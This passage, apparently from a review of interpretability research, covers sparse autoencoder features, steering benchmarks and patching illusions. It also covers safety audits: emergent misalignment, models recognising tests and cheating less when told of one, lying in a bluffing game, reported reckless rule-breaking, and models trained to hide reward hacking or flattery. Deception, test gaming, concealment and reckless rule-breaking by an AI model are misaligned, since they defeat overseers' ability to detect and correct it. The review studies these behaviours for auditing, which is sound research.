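To explain the results on wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues built a small model with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions. One version represented 20 concepts separately and ignored the rest, while the other used superposition to represent more of them. A classifier had to identify the strongest concept in each input. The version with superposition was more accurate on clean data (58% against 50%), but less accurate with 90% wrong labels (26% against 31%) and with noisy inputs (16% against 19%).

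The researchers also give a proof for the simplest case, with two concepts of strengths x₁ and x₂. The monosemantic feature is x₁, the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂, and the classifier has to say whether x₁ is larger than x₂. They measure how well a feature separates the two answers by:

J = (difference between the two means) / (product of the two standard deviations)

When all labels are correct, J is 6.2 for the monosemantic feature and 10.2 for the polysemantic one. Wrong labels reduce J faster for the polysemantic feature, and its J is the lower of the two once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

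This proof gives little support to the idea that monosemantic features are more robust, because J depends on the units of measurement. Halving the polysemantic feature, x₁ − x₂, doubles its J without changing how well it separates the answers. That is enough to keep its J above the monosemantic feature's whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong. The polysemantic feature is ideal for this task, since it is positive exactly when x₁ is larger than x₂. The experiment with 40 concepts doesn't have this problem, but it is only a toy model and its gains under noise are small.

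### Superposition and adversarial attacks

Superposition could also make networks easier to attack. When features have overlapping directions, an attacker can alter one feature's readout by changing many others. In the earlier example with three colours in two dimensions, the readout for red is:

red as read back = red − ½ green − ½ blue

Suppose only red is present, at strength 1, and an attacker can change each colour by at most 0.1. If the colours had separate dimensions, the attacker could lower the readout for red to 0.9 but no further. With superposition, the attacker can also add 0.1 of green and 0.1 of blue, which lowers the readout to 0.8. The effect grows with the number of features. If 1,000 other features each overlap with red by 0.02, changing them all by 0.1 in the most harmful direction moves the readout by 2, which is 20 times as much as changing red itself by 0.1.

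Superposition would link uninterpretable units to weakness against attacks, even if neither causes the other, because it makes units polysemantic and also gives an attacker more ways to alter each feature. This explanation fits the finding that networks with low class selectivity are easier to attack, but it doesn't explain why they are more robust to corrupted inputs.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks were more vulnerable to attack when they stored more features per dimension. Superposition may not be the cause, because a network that represents more features gives an attacker more features to change, even if their directions don't overlap. The researchers also estimated the number of features from the size of the weights, which makes sense in their networks because those networks have to reproduce their inputs at the right strength. In many ordinary classifiers,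 the weights can be scaled up without changing which class gets the highest score, so the estimate could rise without any increase in superposition.

Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that among larger networks, deep and narrow ones were more robust than shallow and wide ones. One might expect the opposite if superposition makes networks easier to attack, because narrow layers have fewer units in which to store features. But the result counts against the superposition explanation only if the narrow networks had more superposition. A deep network can spread its features over more layers, so it may not need to store more of them per unit.

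## Do features with clear descriptions do what the descriptions say?

A feature's description normally comes from the text that activates it, but people often want to know what will happen if they change the feature. Steering with an SAE feature described as "cake" ought to make the model write about cake. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering.

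The researchers trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. The sparsest had about 50 features active on each token and the densest about 820. They measured interpretability with the detection test from SAEBench, averaged over 100 features per SAE.

To measure steering, they added each feature's direction to the activations while the model responded to ten ordinary instructions, and repeated this at six strengths. A judging model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept in the feature's description, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. These ratings give:

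steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and the score is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose the best strength for each feature on five of the instructions, then scored the feature at that strength on the other five.

### Comparing SAEs in pairs

Wang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares SAEs two at a time. A pair is concordant if the more interpretable SAE also steers better, and discordant if it steers worse. Without ties:

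τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Here are four made-up SAEs:

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.20 |

A, B, C and D form six pairs. Only B and C are discordant, since C is more interpretable but B steers better, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. τ depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if D had a steering score of 1.90.

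For the 90 real SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% if the two scores were unrelated.

The researchers also calculated τ within groups of SAEs that shared a design, a level of sparsity or a language model. Averaging these results gave 0.25. However, each group held only one of the three factors fixed. The 18 SAEs of one design, for instance, still differed in sparsity and came from three language models. The link was weakest when sparsity was fixed, at 0.17 on average with a confidence interval that included zero, so sparser SAEs may simply do better on both tests. It also varied greatly with the level of sparsity:

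| Active features per token | τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero.

### Bad descriptions and selected features

The judge looked for the concept in the feature's own description, so a bad description would lower both scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes an SAE feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly but had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors". Steering with it might fill a response with references to Italy, and a judge looking for researchers would rate the concept absent. The description would probably also fail a detection test. Differences in description quality could therefore produce a positive τ even if all the SAEs had equally useful features.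 Each steering score uses only five responses per feature, and noise from such a small sample would instead weaken the correlation.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best, using a method that ignores descriptions. After the words "From my experience," they amplified one feature and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's most likely next token:

change = |log p(after) − log p(before)|

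If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is about 1.39. Keeping only the features with large changes at least doubled the average steering score in each language model, for example from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. Some of this gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several cut-offs and kept the one that steered best for each SAE.

After selection, the link with interpretability seemed to vanish (τ = −0.07). Wang and colleagues concluded that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. But this τ compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement, not with its steering score after selection. For example, an SAE whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by only 100%, even though it steers better both before and after selection. The interpretability score was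 also still averaged over the whole SAE, so the result doesn't show whether the selected features had good descriptions.

Even a comparison of the final steering scores could be misleading, because selecting features by how well they steer can hide whether interpretability predicts steering. Suppose 30% of the features in one SAE steer well, compared with 10% in a less interpretable one. If researchers keep the best 5% from each, all the features they keep will steer well and the two SAEs will look equally good, although the more interpretable one had a larger share of useful features.

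### Steering compared with simpler methods

A weak link between interpretability and steering would matter less if SAE features generally steered well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from a public list of SAE feature descriptions, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

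One of the simplest methods is difference in means. Researchers average a layer's activations on text that contains the concept, subtract the average on text without it, and use the result as a direction. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small number of added weights.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above one without it. Steering uses the same 0-to-2 score as Wang and colleagues' study.

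| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its responses failed completely on at least one of concept, instruction and fluency, because a response with no zero ratings scores at least 1. A single direction can steer better than this. When the researchers trained one direction for each concept to do both tasks, it scored 0.543 on steering and 0.938 on detection.

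Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The detection results support this, because choosing each concept's feature with labelled examples instead of descriptions raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. But it didn't improve steering, so a feature can be good for detecting a concept without being good for making the model write about it.

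The simpler methods have an advantage because they are given either 144 labelled examples per concept or an instruction that names the concept. An SAE needs neither during training and may find concepts that nobody thought to look for, so it is more useful for exploring a model than these scores suggest. The scores are still a good reason for caution about steering with a feature because its description sounds right.

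### Choosing features that steer better

Later work improved steering by choosing features more carefully. Arad and colleagues (2025) selected them by their effect on the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead relied mainly on the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity identified posts with that tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

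Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to LoRA on several forums, although it remained worse than prompting. In one example, the researchers amplified a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking.

Steering became only modestly worse when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering features by their effect on the output. So features that match a human label very closely often have the expected effect. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where Wu and colleagues found that labelled examples improved detection but not steering. A likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues had to choose a feature for every concept, even if none matched well, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches.

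For the same reason, we can't learn much about a typical feature from their results. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the researchers took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different and often more complicated concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original descriptions, and LoRA might have too. The researchers also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B but couldn't steer that model well.

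They found that very sparse SAEs, with about ten active features per token, steer about as well as denser ones. This doesn't contradict the pattern in Wang and colleagues' results, which concerned how well interpretability predicts steering performance.

The judge is another source of error, and may miss some features that do what their descriptions say. Steering with the feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge rated the concept as absent. Steering with a feature for training, apparently athletic training, made the model repeat "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge gave the same rating.

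### Using features to classify text

Classification is a less demanding test than steering because it only requires features to carry information, not to change the model in a particular way. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with raw activations on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B.

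The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers. The alternatives were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network. For each question, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. When they included SAE classifiers among the options, one did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 questions, and average test performance was slightly lower than without them.

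They had expected SAEs to help more when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should overfit less. On average, SAEs didn't help in any of these cases. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains with mislabelled data in image networks.

Bricken and colleagues earlier reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers, but Kantamneni and colleagues show that a weak comparison can produce such an advantage. When both methods used only the last token, the SAE classifier won on 2.2% of the datasets. When it could use its features' highest activity anywhere in the text, it won on 19.6%. But once the ordinary classifiers could also combine information from several tokens, this figure fell to 8.7%.

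SAE classifiers also did worse on eight tasks in which the test text differed from the training text, for instance by being in another language. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers tried the phrase alone in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The description was clear and accurate for English, but someone using the feature to find discussions of living rooms in French would miss most of them.

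Karvonen and colleagues describe absorption, another way a feature can fail to match a simple description. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Activating both on "short" is partly redundant, because the word always starts with S. Since training rewards the SAE for using fewer features, the "short" feature may also come to encode the first letter, leaving the S feature inactive on that word. The S feature might then miss 5% of the words that start with S for no apparent reason. Removing the S feature would also leave the first-letter information for those missed words in place.

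SAE features had one notable success in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, on a dataset of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. For 25% of the sentences, the majority answer from three language models differed from the human label. On those sentences, one SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the language models' answer more often than ordinary logistic regression did, even though the researchers had chosen the feature using the original labels. However, logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset contained errors, so the SAE wasn't necessary for finding the problem.

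### Testing descriptions by intervention

A direct test of a feature's description should check both when the feature is active and what happens when someone changes the feature. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* for descriptions GPT-4 had written of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They began with 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test.

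For each description, a language model wrote sentences containing words or phrases that fitted it. The neurons were active on only 64% of these. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated each neuron, and only 50% of those phrases fitted the neuron's description. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

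Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could have scored so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, the chance that any of the random passages contains it is only about 0.5%, so the error would almost never affect the score.

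In the second part of the study, the researchers changed the neurons' activations. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from this sentence into the model while it processes "The year after 2023 is" should produce "2001" instead of "2024". The researchers did similar tests with numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. These concepts covered about 80,000 of the neurons with descriptions.

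They never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected. That could be because many neurons contribute to each answer, so they also changed groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how strongly GPT-4's descriptions linked them to a concept, then changed the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. For most tasks, this worked no better than changing the same number of random neurons. Descriptions related to numbers did somewhat better than chance.

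A ranking based directly on the neurons' activity worked much better. The top neurons were those active on words for the concept and inactive on other words in the test sentences. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. Knowing when a neuron was active therefore helped predict its effect, but GPT-4's descriptions left out much of this information.

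This makes the study stronger evidence against the descriptions than against interpretable features in general. It also shares the limits of OpenAI's original study, which looked at neurons and used an old model to describe them. Better descriptions of SAE features might match the features' behavior more closely, but a high simulation score wouldn't be enough to show that.

### Interventions that use a path the model normally doesn't

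An intervention can have exactly the expected effect and still give a wrong picture of how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching, in which researchers run a model on one input but copy some of its activations from a run on another. They can also copy only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are how far the activations in runs A and B extend along it, then patching from A into B gives:

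patched activations = activations in B + (p_A − p_B) × **v**

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has three units and simply returns its input, x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third normally passes the input on.

Suppose the input is 3, so h is (3, 0, 3). Researchers patch from a run with an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. This adds 1 to both units and gives (4, 1, 3), so the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The network now behaves as though its input were 5, which makes the direction seem to represent the input, but the third unit is still at 3. The patch used the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which is never active when the network runs normally.

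The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, where the task was to find the name that a sentence doesn't repeat. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving someone milk, the model should answer "Mary". They took a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task and searched it for a direction that would switch the answer when patched. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

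| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All the layer's activations | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% |

Removing a part of the direction that has no influence on later layers eliminated most of the effect, though it should have made no difference if the direction carried the information. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, which also suggests that the layer doesn't normally supply this information.

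The method worked better on the running total to which each layer adds its output. A direction found there removed 140.7% of the preference, and still removed 127.5% after the same check. The risk is greater inside a layer because the layer has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions inside it can vary without affecting anything later. A search for a direction that changes the answer can easily combine one of these dimensions with a direction that is normally inactive.

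Makelov and colleagues think the same mechanism explains why other researchers could change a fact in a model by editing a layer that didn't seem to store it. Such an edit may create a new path to the answer instead of changing the one the model normally uses.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

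The three-unit network shows why "illusory" is hard to define. Along the supposedly illusory direction, the activation is x/√2 and the output weight is √2. Their product, x, is the network's whole output, and the contributions from everything at right angles to this direction add up to zero. If we describe the network with rotated axes, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, but they argue that GPT-2 is different because the equivalent rotation would have to mix activations from separate parts of the model.

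The check in the table is useful whichever side is right about the definition, because it can show when an effect depends on activations that would otherwise not affect the model's later layers. Steering raises a similar concern, since it often pushes activations much further than ordinary text does. Steering with a baseball feature might make a model write about baseball even if the model normally uses a different feature to do so.

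### Several explanations for one network

Very different explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible explanations of a single small network. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that almost any algorithm can be matched to a network if researchers can map the network's activations to the algorithm's steps without restriction.

A small example shows how a mapping can do this. Suppose a network must determine whether two binary inputs, *a* and *b*, differ. Its first layer only copies the inputs into two units, and later layers compare them. Someone claims that the first layer already computes the answer. To test this, they describe the layer's state using two new variables, *s* and *r*, where *s* is the answer (1 if *a* and *b* differ) and *r* equals *a*. They then switch *s*, keep *r* fixed, and translate the result back into values for the two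 units.

| Original *a*, *b* | *s*, *r* | *s*, *r* after the switch | New *a*, *b* | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The output matches the new value of *s* every time, so the claim passes the test. But the first layer never compared the inputs. The researcher made the comparison in the mapping by calculating *s* from *a* and *b*.

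One defence is to restrict the mapping. If *s* had to be a single unit, the claim would fail. Copying the first unit from a run with inputs 1, 0 into a run with inputs 0, 1 should change nothing, because the answer is 1 in both. Instead it gives 1, 1, and the output becomes 0. Researchers usually allow directions as well as single units, since features often don't line up with units. But any restriction will make the test reject a true explanation if the network represents something in a more complicated way than the restriction allows.

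Researchers can also test a mapping on combinations of inputs that they didn't use to create it. Twenty inputs of 0 or 1 have more than a million combinations, and a mapping that only lists the right values for 1,000 of them would be useless for the rest. But a flexible mapping might learn to compare the inputs itself, and it would then pass on new combinations too. Applying the same procedure to an untrained network would help reveal this, much as random baselines do for SAEs. If the procedure works equally well there, the mapping is probably doing the computation itself.

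Preferring simpler explanations can produce misleading ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs. Researchers use them to trace how features in one layer affect those in later layers. A cross-layer transcoder approximates the outputs of a model's layers using a small number of active features, each of which can contribute to several layers. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder replaced multi-step computations with a sum of one-step shortcuts, so it reproduced the model's behaviour but didn't show how the model arrived at it. The usual penalty for having many active features encouraged these shortcuts, and there is preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models.

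For instance, a model might name a state's capital by first identifying the state a city is in, while the transcoder connects the city directly to the capital. Both accounts predict the same answer on ordinary text. Changing the model's own representation of the state could distinguish them, because only the two-step account predicts that the model would then name a different capital. Arora and colleagues made this kind of change to groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's answer changed.

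## Do interpretable features show whether a language model is safe?

An interpretable feature might help auditors find a hazard that a language model's answers may not reveal, such as a hidden aim. Separately, models with more interpretable features might be safer overall. Nearly all the research concerns particular hazards, and there seems to be no study that ranks language models by interpretability and checks whether the highest-ranked ones behave more safely.

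### The toxic persona feature

Training a language model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

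The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer and used it to look for the cause:

1. They gave the model 44 prompts before and after the harmful training, and measured how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They took 1,000 features with large rises and steered the original model with each one to see whether it would misbehave.
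3. They kept the ten with the strongest effects, and found that steering in the opposite direction made the misaligned models behave better.
4. They read the passages that most activated these ten features to work out what each one represented.

The most effective feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so it was named "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model had become more deceptive, although it scored 0% on the main test of misalignment.

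Wang and colleagues then mixed good training examples with bad ones. The toxic persona feature became much more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Monitoring the feature would have given an earlier warning than testing behaviour. But a threshold low enough to detect 5% bad examples would also flag models that had passed the behaviour test, so the feature may be a better sign of bad training data than of a dangerous model.

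Later work supports the main finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) in every model studied, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers extracted persona directions before any harmful training and then intervened on them, using random directions as a control. This makes it less likely that the persona only describes damage already done by fine-tuning.

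Interpretability played a smaller part in the discovery than the feature's name suggests. Wang and colleagues selected features by how their activity changed and how they affected behaviour, so a feature that nobody could describe would still have passed both tests. The descriptions mainly helped explain why the bad advice affected the model's answers on other subjects. The model had probably learned to imitate unpleasant characters from its original training text, and the bad advice strengthened that imitation.

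It was also an easy case, as the researchers acknowledge. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it reliably, and had versions of the model from just before and just after a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An auditor who didn't already suspect a problem could find it difficult to notice them there, because most of the strongly changed features in the follow-up study had no apparent connection to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure.

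### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, an account of the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that the model does not always mention a test it recognises in its reasoning. Anthropic also reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware of breaking rules at the time. Someone who saw only the actions could not have told whether the model broke the rules knowingly or by mistake.

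Anthropic has also used features to monitor training. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, an automated system sampled training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and checked features for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), deception, distress and awareness of being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary, reports that the SAE's features had names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

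The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of the model's behaviour in audits, and a judging model rated the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected this awareness to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

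| Model | Transcripts rated 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

These percentages depend on how often a model reacts to a test and on how easily the investigator can read its internals. If Mythos 5.2 had clearer features than Opus 5, its percentage could be higher even if it were no more aware of tests. A more interpretable model might look less safe only because auditors could see more of its problems.

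cheema objects that the system card gives almost no indication of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards, suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave it a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts normally and in 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it work this out.

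Auditors could measure the effect more directly by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether it behaves worse. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic tried this kind of intervention on Mythos Preview. But auditors would have to find the representation first, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

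### Detecting harmful requests

Developers can often detect a known hazard without interpretable features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of recognising harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. One was a linear probe, which can use every activation in a layer. The other used only one or a few SAE features, a restriction the researchers expected to help with unfamiliar requests.

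They trained the probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some requests were deliberately confusing. For example, a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters contains alarming words but doesn't ask for an answer.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new requests, where guessing gives 0.5. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap. The SAE's approximation of the activations also lost some information, since a linear probe that used it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new requests.

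This is evidence against SAE features, but not against the idea that models represent human concepts. Harmful intent is a concept people can name, and the linear probe's direction tracked it almost perfectly. No SAE feature or small group of features tracked it as well.

SAE features did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before training the final probes, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's score. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar faults.

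Results for deception are similar. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features with raw activations from one layer of Gemma-2-27B, and the SAE features were generally no better or slightly worse at detecting lies.

### Features labelled as deception

An auditor without labelled examples of lies might look for features whose descriptions mention deception. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested this approach with a game between two teams. The model receives a made-up transcript of the game and is told that it is one team's secret leader. The other players then ask which team it is on, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

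Most of the relevant features in an SAE for Gemma stayed inactive during the lies, including ones described as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception, but turning them down didn't stop the lies. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

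Descriptions often fail causal tests, but the problem here may be more specific. The passages used to write a description such as "deception and betrayal" probably state explicitly that someone has lied. In one version of the game, the model's lie was "I am a Snail". These words don't mention deception, so there is no reason to expect a feature that responds to the topic of lying to be active when a model tells a lie.

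The evidence is limited. Each model played 2 to 30 times, the researchers call their findings preliminary, and bluffing in a game may differ from deceiving a user. In a second experiment, they gave a model 149 prompts offering a chance to trade on inside information. The overall pattern of SAE activity separated prompts on which the model traded from those on which it refused to. But the most distinctive features were for things like securities regulation and quantities in structured data, so they may have tracked differences in the prompts' wording instead of the model's decision.

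Features selected by comparing truthful and deceptive examples separate the two better. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), researchers told models to answer either truthfully or deceptively and looked for the SAE features that differed most. One was active almost exclusively under truthful instructions. But it may only be responding to the instruction, and a model that deceived people on its own initiative would have no instruction to lie.

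Features whose descriptions mention deception can also detect lies well as a group. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a classifier that used 1,598 such features, chosen by keywords such as "lie" and "deceit". After training on labelled responses, it caught most lies and flagged only 0.1% of honest responses. To tell whether the descriptions mattered, researchers would need to compare this classifier with one that used 1,598 random features.

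### Auditing models with planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective without being told what it was. The result is encouraging for auditing, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of interpretable features, because Marks and colleagues also used methods that need no access to a model's internals. One such method is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can expose things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

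In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and a bias against AI regulation. They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways and used two methods to teach it not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

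With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second language model write many different openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped with the bias against AI regulation in one version of the model:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
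|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model that describes another's activations in words | 14 |
| Automated text completion | 15 |

The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the model about AI policy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. For this model, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might use such clues better.

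A good tool should also reveal something the auditor couldn't learn by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 720 small models, each trained to answer yes or no by applying a hidden rule to ten facts. For instance, a model might agree to a risky request only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

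Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help the best possible predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool gives about the model's decision beyond what the model's earlier answers and explanations reveal. If I is 0.02, the gain can be at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool can't help, however clear its output is.

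When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave false explanations or none, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs gave no reliable benefit. Gradients measure which facts affect the decision, whereas the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values. A feature for "logging is off" may have an accurate description and be active at the right time, but an auditor also needs to know whether the model would have decided differently with logging on.

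The SAEs came from a public collection made for the original Gemma model, so they may have missed features that appeared during the later training. More generally, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from planted behaviours can depend heavily on how researchers planted them, and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

### What it means to find nothing

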